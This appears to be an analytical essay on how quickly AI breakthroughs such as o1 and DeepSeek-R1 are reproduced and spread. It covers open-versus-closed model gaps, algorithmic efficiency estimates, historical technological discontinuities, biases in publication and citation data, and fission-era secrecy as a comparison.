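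By 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a preview model with similar mathematics scores. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems, against 79.2 percent for the full o1 that OpenAI had released in December. Outsiders had matched o1 in 130 days, or 4.3 months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly outscored both on the AIME by late March, about six months after OpenAI's announcement.

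DeepSeek had already done some of the work for R1 by September. In February 2024, it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematics. It also had a strong base model to train, DeepSeek-V3. The 4.3 months are best understood as the time a well-prepared group needed once it knew the approach worked.

The final training of DeepSeek-R1 was cheap by the standards of the field. heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reports that it cost $294,000 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, which would pay for about 12 days at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The base model had cost roughly $6 million, according to the Daily Star's *DeepSeek R1 is now a peer-reviewed AI model*, but a group without its own base model could download one.

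DeepSeek described its method and released the trained model, but not the full code and data. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the many groups that tried to recreate the missing parts, some of which reached comparable performance with open data and similar training. By March 2025 a team led by ByteDance had slightly beaten DeepSeek's published result for reinforcement learning on a smaller model, with half as many training steps. In September an AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) said that almost all of that year's reinforcement-learning work on language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

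Each interval below runs from the first public demonstration of a breakthrough to later work from outside the original organization. For the transformer, the clear improvement is GPT-1, which put Google's design to a new use.

| Breakthrough | Months to first reproduction | Months to equal performance | Months to clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, October 2012 | 12 | At most 13 | At most 13 |
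| Transformer, June 2017 | 5 | 5 | 12 (GPT-1) |
| BERT, October 2018 | 5 (SciBERT) | At most 9 | 9 (RoBERTa) |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 12 (similar models); 23 (strict replication) | 7 (Gopher, then unpublished) | 7 (Gopher) |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | 7 (less accurate) | 19 | 25 |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | 4 | 4 | 13 (Boltz-2) |
| o1, September 2024 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The two most recent breakthroughs have the shortest times to equal performance, but seven famous cases can't establish a trend. They are famous partly because others followed them up, so breakthroughs that nobody managed to copy would be missing from the table.

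### A jump in hacking ability in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, both in April 2026. A few weeks is too short for one company to have trained such a model in response to the other, so the two companies must have been working towards the same ability in parallel. The time between their announcements therefore shows how close the race was rather than how fast either could copy the other.

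Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took longer. The best one AISI had tested by the summer, GLM-5.2, was released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai and performed about as well as closed models from before the April jump. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability as of 16 October. That places it level with the closed frontier of mid-March to mid-April, so it had either just reached the level of the April models or just missed it.

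GLM-5.3 could do harmful work. Firefox's makers publish security fixes some time before users receive them, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

### Rediscovery and imitation

Copying a model's outputs is much easier than working out how its developers built it. In distillation, developers train one model on text that another has produced. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees of its later *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. But R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text from other companies' models.

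The best evidence for rediscovery is R1-Zero, an earlier version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning. It reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek addressed these problems in R1. The company trained on thousands of readable examples it had collected, applied reinforcement learning, trained on a larger selection of good answers, and applied reinforcement learning again. Other groups then got similar gains from reinforcement learning on smaller models, so the method works without o1's outputs. These results don't show where every example in R1's own training came from.

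Imitation can be efficient. DeepSeek trained two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The one trained with reinforcement learning solved 47 percent of the AIME problems, and the one trained on examples prepared with R1 solved 72.6 percent. At the end of January 2025, a Stanford-led group trained a model of the same size on just 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. This would not have worked without a strong base model and a teacher model that showed its reasoning.

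A short lag can mean either that rivals rediscovered the method or that they imitated another model's outputs. If they rediscovered it, they can improve it, and they might have found it soon anyway. Imitators depend on a model that someone else has already built and may struggle to surpass it. Hiding a model's reasoning makes imitation harder but does little to prevent rediscovery. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published its GPT-3 results, another developer would have reached the same capabilities or discovered the underlying scaling laws about six months later, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months.

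### The gap between open and closed models

The lag between open and closed models is a useful measure because it draws on many releases, not only the famous ones. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

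"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the scores on many random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Both estimates are uncertain by several points, so Kimi could count as having caught up despite its lower score. If Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the average gap would be six months.

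| Measure | Models or period | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Hacking, AISI | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Hacking, AISI | Two leading open models of 2026 | 4–7 |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, uses a simpler method. It sets score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, on 17 tests and measures how long it took an open model to reach each threshold after the first closed model did. In 2026 the gap was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models may be training too closely to the public questions, which would inflate their models' scores. Some testers also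 ran open models through outside providers, and faults in those services could have widened the gap on the private tests.

On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed, but most of its comparison came before the April jump. Epoch's increase from three months to four is too small to mean much, since one figure covers almost three years and the other five months. These results give no good reason to think the gap is shrinking overall.

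Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

All these figures compare released models. The leading companies sometimes keep their best models private for months, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so the gap to their best internal models is probably larger. But an open developer may take six months to match a closed model because it has fewer chips, even if it understood the method in the first week.

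### Why AI is faster, and what slows it down

AI researchers can post a paper on the day they finish it, whereas the first paper on high-temperature superconductors appeared eight months after the first measurement. When AI results come out late, the developer has often chosen to wait. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

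Shared code saves more time. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, two free tools for training a model across many chips, helped several groups build models similar to GPT-3, including OPT-175B. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools, data and smaller models leads to the spread of the large model. This can happen even if the original developer never releases its model.

Skills and hardware also carry over from one breakthrough to the next. An engineer who has trained a transformer on text can apply much of the same knowledge, and the same chips, to images or proteins. By contrast, a biologist who joined the oncogene bandwagon had to learn new techniques and might have needed new equipment.

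Money can make up for some missing skill. In Cottier's model, a group with about $2 million for compute could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 only with talent and hardware found at the top three to seven AI laboratories, and it would have had to get nearly everything right the first time. With $10 million, it could have made mistakes and still succeeded with about four people who had two years of relevant experience between them.

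The most expensive training runs have since grown beyond those budgets. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3 needed. Few organizations can pay for that, so a breakthrough that only works at such a scale would spread slowly at first. But followers usually need less compute than the pioneer did. Kimi K2.5, an open model, came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. It scored within two points of GPT-5 and, by Epoch's estimates, took about a tenth as much compute to train.

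## How much progress comes from single breakthroughs

A tenfold reduction in compute, like the one that separates Kimi K2.5 from GPT-5, can come from one good idea or from many small ones. The difference matters because the speed of AI takeoff depends on both the size of the first jump and how fast other groups build on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous system becomes affordable once training is 1,000 times as efficient as it is today. One breakthrough makes training 10 times as efficient, and follow-on work then improves efficiency by 26 percent every month. Twenty of these improvements supply the remaining factor of 100 (1.26²⁰ ≈ 102), so the system becomes affordable 20 months after the breakthrough. If the breakthrough had instead made training 500 times as efficient, only a factor of two would remain, which would take three months.

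Because the gains multiply, logarithms give the fairest division of credit. The tenfold breakthrough supplies log 10 / log 1,000, or one third, of the total, and each small improvement supplies about 3.3 percent. Subtraction makes the breakthrough's share depend on when it occurs. It accounts for less than 1 percent of the rise if it comes first and takes efficiency from 1 to 10, but 90 percent if it comes last and takes efficiency from 100 to 1,000.

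### Large jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts wanted to know how easy it is to find very large jumps in past technology. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Discover magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. They looked for measurable trends related to each suggestion and set aside many because they could not find data. They ended up with 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs.

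AI Impacts called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if, in a researcher's judgment, it clearly broke with an established trend. To convert a jump into years, a researcher first had to decide whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, and when the trend began. The method subtracts the years since the last record, so a century's worth of progress made all at once doesn't count as a discontinuity if it follows a century without progress.

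*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that produced large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and the yttrium superconductor of 1987. The lanthanum superconductor of 1986 made too small a jump for the list, so the large jump in superconductivity came from follow-on work. The yttrium superconductor raised the record superconducting temperature from 35 to 93 K, which is 45 percent of the total rise since 1985.

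Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump, and such jumps supplied 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. These figures are hard to turn into a forecast for AI. Grace calculates that an average trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any year, which implies about a 1 percent chance over ten years. But 1.4 percent of new data points were such jumps, so if AI set 50 records on a measure in those ten years, the chance of at least one such jump would be about 50 percent. The 1 percent estimate is probably too low for a field as fast as AI, and the 50 percent estimate is probably too high because AI developers often set records weeks apart and by small margins.

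Faster growth also tended to follow jumps. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this link as a quick observation that needs checking. AI Impacts found that the superconducting record rose by 5.7 K a year after the yttrium compound, but its data end in 1993, when growth slowed to nearly its old pace. A jump may therefore signal several fast years rather than a permanently higher rate.

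The study's main weakness is that the researchers were looking for dramatic cases, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The results also depend on the metric. The first Atlantic telegraph cable was a discontinuity of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics. The six trends that measured a product's overall performance had no large discontinuities. This is mildly reassuring for AI, where overall performance matters most, but six trends are very few.

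### How fast language models became more efficient

Neither of the AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years. Researchers can measure progress in language models more directly, by estimating how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error in predicting text, *L*, to its number of parameters, *N*, and the number of tokens it learned from, *D*:

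*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as increasing *N* and *D* by fixed percentages each year, and found the percentages that best fit the data. They estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The uncertainty is large, and in the published version Ho and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of about two to 22 months for the halving time.

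Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold saving, though no comparison in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. The transformer accounts for an estimated 7.2-fold saving (range 3.3 to 46). On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20 percent of the total, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

The best-known advance in language modelling would therefore not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. At this pace, a ten-year jump would mean 15 halvings at once, or a 33,000-fold reduction. The absence of such jumps in AI is thus only weak evidence against a tenfold jump, which would equal little more than two years of progress but could still matter a great deal.

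### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the ideas behind the halving every eight months. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, they reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the savings partly overlap. The twenty small improvements in the invented example might therefore not reach a hundredfold in practice.

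The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended the curves for both architectures to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 level on the long-run trend for notable models, and added their estimates for other changes.

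| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text (DeepMind, 2022) | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes examined | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes whose benefit grows with scale supply 88 percent of the total. Simple algebra shows why the transformer's lead keeps growing. Suppose the removable part of the error falls as *aC*^(−*p*) for an LSTM trained with compute *C*, and as *bC*^(−*q*) for a transformer, where *q* is larger than *p*. An LSTM that matches the transformer needs compute *C*′, where *aC*′^(−*p*) = *bC*^(−*q*). Solving for the ratio gives

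*C*′/*C* = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*p*) × *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

The saving therefore rises as a power of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a modern transformer's advantage grew about 63 percent a year, while the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. That implies an exponent of about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.2 times as large.

This growth requires no new ideas. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage, which comes from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Measured progress is therefore either 63 percent a year or zero, depending on which older design the researcher chooses for comparison. This choice also explains much of the difference between the two estimates of the transformer's share. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 20 percent is based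 on a nearly fixed saving, while the 72 percent estimate includes everything the transformer gained from later increases in compute.

The 352-fold figure is much less certain than the growing advantage in the experiments. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, accepts that scale matters but objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" from small LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, since few researchers have tried to scale them up.

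Some evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate the effect of scale. They assumed that mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its advantage also grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10²² operations, and the other estimates a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰.

### How much follow-on work has added

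In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that, beyond the transformer and the correct settings for it, work on the algorithm itself has improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, which he considers surprisingly little. His estimate excludes improvements in data, in fitting software to particular chips and in handling long texts.

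Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years. He suggests that better data cut the cost 8-fold, cheaper hardware 6-fold, better algorithms 5-fold and better use of the hardware 2.5-fold. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

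The question bears on an older dispute over whether AI researchers quickly get close to the best results that their data and hardware allow, or whether thousands of person-years of further improvements usually remain. Byrnes thinks the history of language models weakly favours the first view, which fits his expectation of a sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI. If he is right, a breakthrough delivers most of its algorithmic gain early, and the period of follow-on work gives less warning than a long series of 26 percent improvements would.

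Readers challenged Byrnes's estimate. One listed many techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a training method called Muon, which the reader credited with about a twofold saving by itself. The Gundlach team replied that several of these techniques are important but that its paper covers only 2012 to 2023. Byrnes had first estimated the later savings at three- to fivefold and raised the figure to tenfold after such comments, which suggests the estimate is rough.

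Another reader objected that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model outperform a larger one trained without it. All these estimates leave it out, which is a serious omission. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models on some tests was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. An advance of that size would match the breakthrough in the invented example, and it came seven years after the transformer.

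Better data may have contributed more than better algorithms, as Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. They estimated a combined reduction of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate reductions.

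The comparison starts after the transformer, so it measures follow-on work and leaves out the breakthrough. Its largest training runs used only about a millionth of the compute of leading models, which Ho and colleagues estimate were trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2024. Patel and Han warn that some design changes help mainly at larger scale, and that careful selection of text may help small models most. Their results still show that a field can make substantial progress by improving its data while the basic design stays nearly the same.

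Nobody knows the total rate of progress well enough to say what share comes from a single breakthrough. Ho now guesses that all software improvements together cut the compute needed about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of two to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for models that catch up with earlier ones. A reply on LessWrong attributes most of that speed to comparisons with a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, that were easy to beat.

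### Breakthroughs that look small at first

An idea whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. If a new design breaks even with the old one at some amount of compute, and its advantage grows as compute to the power 0.35, roughly as the transformer's did, then it would be less efficient than the old design in tests that use less compute than that.

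| Compute, relative to the break-even point | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, relative to the old design | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

A university group that tested the design at a hundredth of the break-even compute would find it five times worse than the old one and would probably drop it. At 10,000 times the break-even compute, the same design would be 25 times better.

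How much warning this gives depends on when somebody finds the idea. If researchers find it when the largest training runs are near the break-even point, its advantage grows gradually as they scale up. Compute growing 4.1-fold a year would take a little over three years to increase a hundredfold and make the new design five times better. But if nobody finds the idea until the largest runs are 10,000 times past the break-even point, the first company to try it at full scale gets a 25-fold improvement at once. Forethought argues more generally that delay can make such a discovery more powerful.

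Forethought also argues that large advantages are hard to overlook. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, so a developer who tried one would notice. This limits how long a very valuable idea can stay hidden, if someone with enough compute tries it. Few organizations can run that test, and they may have reasons to keep the result private.

Small tests can also make a change look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A single small experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against a change. Testing at several scales is better, because it can show a new design improving before it pulls ahead. In the table, the new design rises from 0.2 to 0.45 between the two smallest tests, although it loses both. A forecast based on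 this trend would still depend on the trend continuing, which is also the weak point of the 352-fold estimate.

The first non-stop Atlantic flight shows how a gradual trend can produce a sudden jump in a record. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When one had the range to cross, in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Forecasters could have seen this coming years ahead by following the speed and range of planes, but not by watching the crossing record alone.

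## What publication data miss

Researchers mostly measure how fast a field exploits a discovery by counting papers, authors and citations. These counts are incomplete, and the gaps can make the field look faster or slower than it was.

### The trouble with famous cases

Oncogenes, the cuprates and CRISPR are famous partly because many researchers followed them up quickly. A discovery that needed 30 years of follow-on work, or never got any, is less likely to come to mind when someone lists breakthroughs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 promising discoveries lead to a large improvement within two years, 30 do so after about ten years, and 50 never do. If historians remember 80 percent of the fast ones, 20 percent of the slow ones and none of the rest, their list will contain 16 fast cases and six slow ones. Fast cases will then make up almost three quarters of the list, compared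 with a fifth of all the discoveries.

A fairer sample would include every idea that meets a fixed test at the start and follow them all, including the failures. Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, came close. They used a program to find phrases in the titles and abstracts of 38 million articles and kept the 56,540 that first appeared between 1993 and 2016. They then counted the articles that used each phrase in each year after it appeared. "Smartphone" and "gene ontology" reached between 900 and 1,450 articles a year, while a random sample of 100 phrases from 1993 averaged at most 35. Cheng and colleagues conclude that ideas usually take hold slowly, unlike the famous ones.

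A phrase is an imperfect stand-in for an idea. The list includes some phrases that aren't research ideas at all, such as YouTube and Hurricane Katrina. "CRISPR" enters it in 2002, as the name of a pattern in bacterial DNA, ten years before anyone showed that the pattern could be the basis of a gene-editing tool, so a count from that year starts too early. Counts may more often start too late. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) examined 880 founding papers in physics and found that 79 percent do not contain, in their title or abstract, the phrase that physicists now use for the discovery. Other physicists usually supplied the name later. A count that begins with the name leaves out the slow early years and makes the idea seem to spread faster than it did. Phrase-finding programs also recognize only phrases that occur fairly often, so ideas that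 vanished at once are probably missing even from this list.

How fast the average new phrase spreads is weak evidence of how fast rivals would copy an AI system that plainly works. A better sample for that question would be every system that, on the day of its release, was at least a year ahead of the trend on a chosen set of tests, including any that nobody managed to match.

Recent discoveries cause a further problem, because the slow ones haven't had time to pay off. Say that half of another 100 discoveries are ten years old and half are two years old. In each half, ten paid off within two years. Of the 40 others in the older half, 12 paid off later. So far 32 discoveries have paid off, and 20 of them, or 63 percent, did so within two years. But the younger half has had no chance to produce slow successes. The usual correction is to multiply the fractions still waiting at each stage:

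80/100 × 28/40 = 0.56

Forty-four percent of discoveries yield results within ten years, but only 20 percent do so within the first two. A list of recent AI breakthroughs has the same bias if it includes only those that somebody has already copied.

### Citation and use

The physicists and historians who fitted the contagion model to the spread of Feynman diagrams could not rely on citations to identify adopters. Some authors cited the papers by Feynman and Dyson without using the diagrams, and others used the diagrams without citing the papers. The researchers had to go through the journals by hand, page by page.

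These two errors partly cancel in a total, but they probably come at different times. Many authors cite a discovery soon after it appears because it is news, and many use it years later without citing anyone. If so, citations rise and fall earlier than actual use, and the field seems to take up the idea and drop it faster than it did.

Meng and colleagues measured the later error, which they call hidden citation. They examined the passages around each citation in more than 700,000 physics papers, and a computer model sorted the phrases and the cited papers into topics. A phrase counted as a topic's catchphrase if more than 95 percent of its appearances were in that topic. "Quantum discord" qualified, with 1,916 of 1,919 appearances in one topic, whereas "quantum mechanics" is too general to point to any particular paper. A paper counted as a founding paper if it received more than 5 percent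 of the topic's citations. A hidden citation occurs when a paper uses a topic's catchphrase but cites none of its founding papers.

Meng and colleagues found 343 physics topics with hidden citations. Founding papers averaged 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one, and the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8. The average may overstate the typical case. On the study's trend line, a topic with 5,000 ordinary citations has only about 1,000 hidden ones, so a few extreme papers such as the one on inflation probably pull the average up. The researchers warn that dividing a topic's hidden citations among its founding papers is imprecise.

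The more often a topic comes up, the less likely authors are to cite its founding papers (the correlation is −0.61). The number of citations the topic already has makes almost no difference. Much of the credit goes to a review or textbook instead. For most of the topics the researchers traced in detail, about 60 percent of the papers that mentioned the topic without citing the original cited another paper that did. Computer science shows the same pattern, even in a topic as young as deep reinforcement learning. Mentions don't quite measure use, since a physicist can mention cosmic inflation in an introduction without using the theory in the rest of the paper.

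Hidden citations matter a good deal for judging how important an idea is, but little for judging how fast it takes off. *Metrics and Mechanisms* (Wu, Kittur and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example that nobody cites Galileo for the claim that the earth goes round the sun. The chance that a paper mentioning a topic also cites a founding paper falls by about 20 percent over 20 years, or roughly 1.1 percent a year. If the number of papers using an idea doubled every two years, citations to it would double every 2.07 years. The error becomes noticeable only after growth has stopped, when steady use looks like a slow decline.

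Paper counts are more likely to exaggerate speed. Wu and colleagues note that the number of scientific papers grows exponentially, while the number of new concepts grows roughly linearly. The number of papers on a topic can therefore double just because the total number of papers has doubled, without the topic attracting a larger share of researchers' attention.

### Publication delay

Scientists finish their work some time before others can read it. If the delay is *d*₁ for the breakthrough and *d*₂ for the follow-on work, then

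observed lag = true lag + *d*₂ − *d*₁

Equal delays cancel out. The formula applies to groups that work in parallel or hear the news privately. But if the followers have to wait for the published paper, *d*₁ is part of the true lag.

Posting a paper as a preprint, before a journal has reviewed it, shortens the citation lag even if the research takes just as long. Physicists began posting preprints on arXiv in 1991, and AI researchers now post most of their work there. Suppose someone reads a new paper and spends six months developing the idea and writing up the result. If a journal takes another nine months to publish it, the citation appears 15 months after the first paper. With a preprint, the citation appears after six months, which cuts the lag by 60 percent.

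The drop is partly real, however, because the next group can also start nine months sooner, so a chain of three improvements takes 18 months instead of 45. Comparing citation lags from the 1980s with those in AI today therefore exaggerates how much faster individual researchers have become, but it may be about right for the field as a whole. The adoption latencies in the contagion model are ambiguous in the same way, since they run until a researcher's first publication and so include the publication delay.

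### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Over Christmas their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace how the news spread. Frisch told Niels Bohr on 3 January 1939, and Bohr sailed for the United States four days later. Physicists at Princeton had heard by 16 January. A Columbia University team confirmed fission on 25 January, and a team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington saw it on 28 January. Both teams did this before Meitner and Frisch's explanation appeared in print in February.

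Physicists were just as quick to recognize the importance of fission. According to the review *Nuclear Fission* (1940), many felt sure within weeks that it would be the most important discovery of 1939. In January 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton published a survey of fission research with 133 numbered references, which JF Ptak Science Books' *Louis Turner's Review of Published Work on Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940* (2013) reproduces. Nine of the references date from 1938 and 104 from 1939, an average of two a week that year. Some references list several papers, so the number of papers is higher.

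Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about nuclear weapons since the early 1930s. He spent the spring of 1939 trying to persuade other physicists to withhold their results (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). Leading American and British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not, partly because it doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and whoever published first would get the credit and perhaps the funding. In April the group published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. The paper helped start official research programmes in Britain and Germany, which Szilard had wanted to prevent.

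When war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. American physicists kept publishing until June 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on the subject before printing them. His committee of physicists held back the sensitive ones, without any order from the government. Some authors were already withholding their own work. Szilard had persuaded a Columbia student to hold back a doctoral thesis that was in proof.

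*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, gives a second reason for the silence. So many physicists had moved into war work that editors soon had hardly any papers to send. Meanwhile, the work was growing. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 for it in February 1940, and by November 1941 the government had approved 16 projects worth about $300,000. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. By 1944 the project employed more than 100,000 people, and in July 1945 it tested the first nuclear weapon.

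The chain reaction came just under four years after the discovery of fission, and the weapon about six and a half years after it. Someone who knew only the journals would have seen a burst of papers and then a collapse, much as with polywater, and might have concluded that fission had come to nothing. Even physicists who could read every paper in 1939 misjudged the pace. According to Badash and colleagues, these physicists mostly expected a weapon, if one was possible, to be work for the next generation.

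Secrecy can slow a rival's work as well as hide one's own. Fermi's group did not publish a measurement that reactor designers needed. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and gave up on a material that would have worked. Weart thinks publishing the correct value might have changed the course of the war, though it is hard to know how much difference it would have made.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for papers on fission and found nothing from the previous two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, he concluded that other countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His inference was good because nobody had refuted fission. When a field fails, other scientists usually publish refutations before they leave, as they did with polywater, and the people who worked on it start publishing on other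 subjects.

### What AI companies keep to themselves

Szilard's pact failed because any group that withheld its results risked losing credit and money to one that published. But an AI company that publishes a good method helps its rivals, so it will often keep the method secret even without a pact.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its sources of text and the compute used to train it. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed the questions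 and the list of companies. Outside inspection does not always make findings public either. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published an assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, but the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

All of this suggests that the leading companies disclose less than they used to. But outsiders can't calculate what share of research these companies still publish, because they don't know how much the companies leave unpublished.

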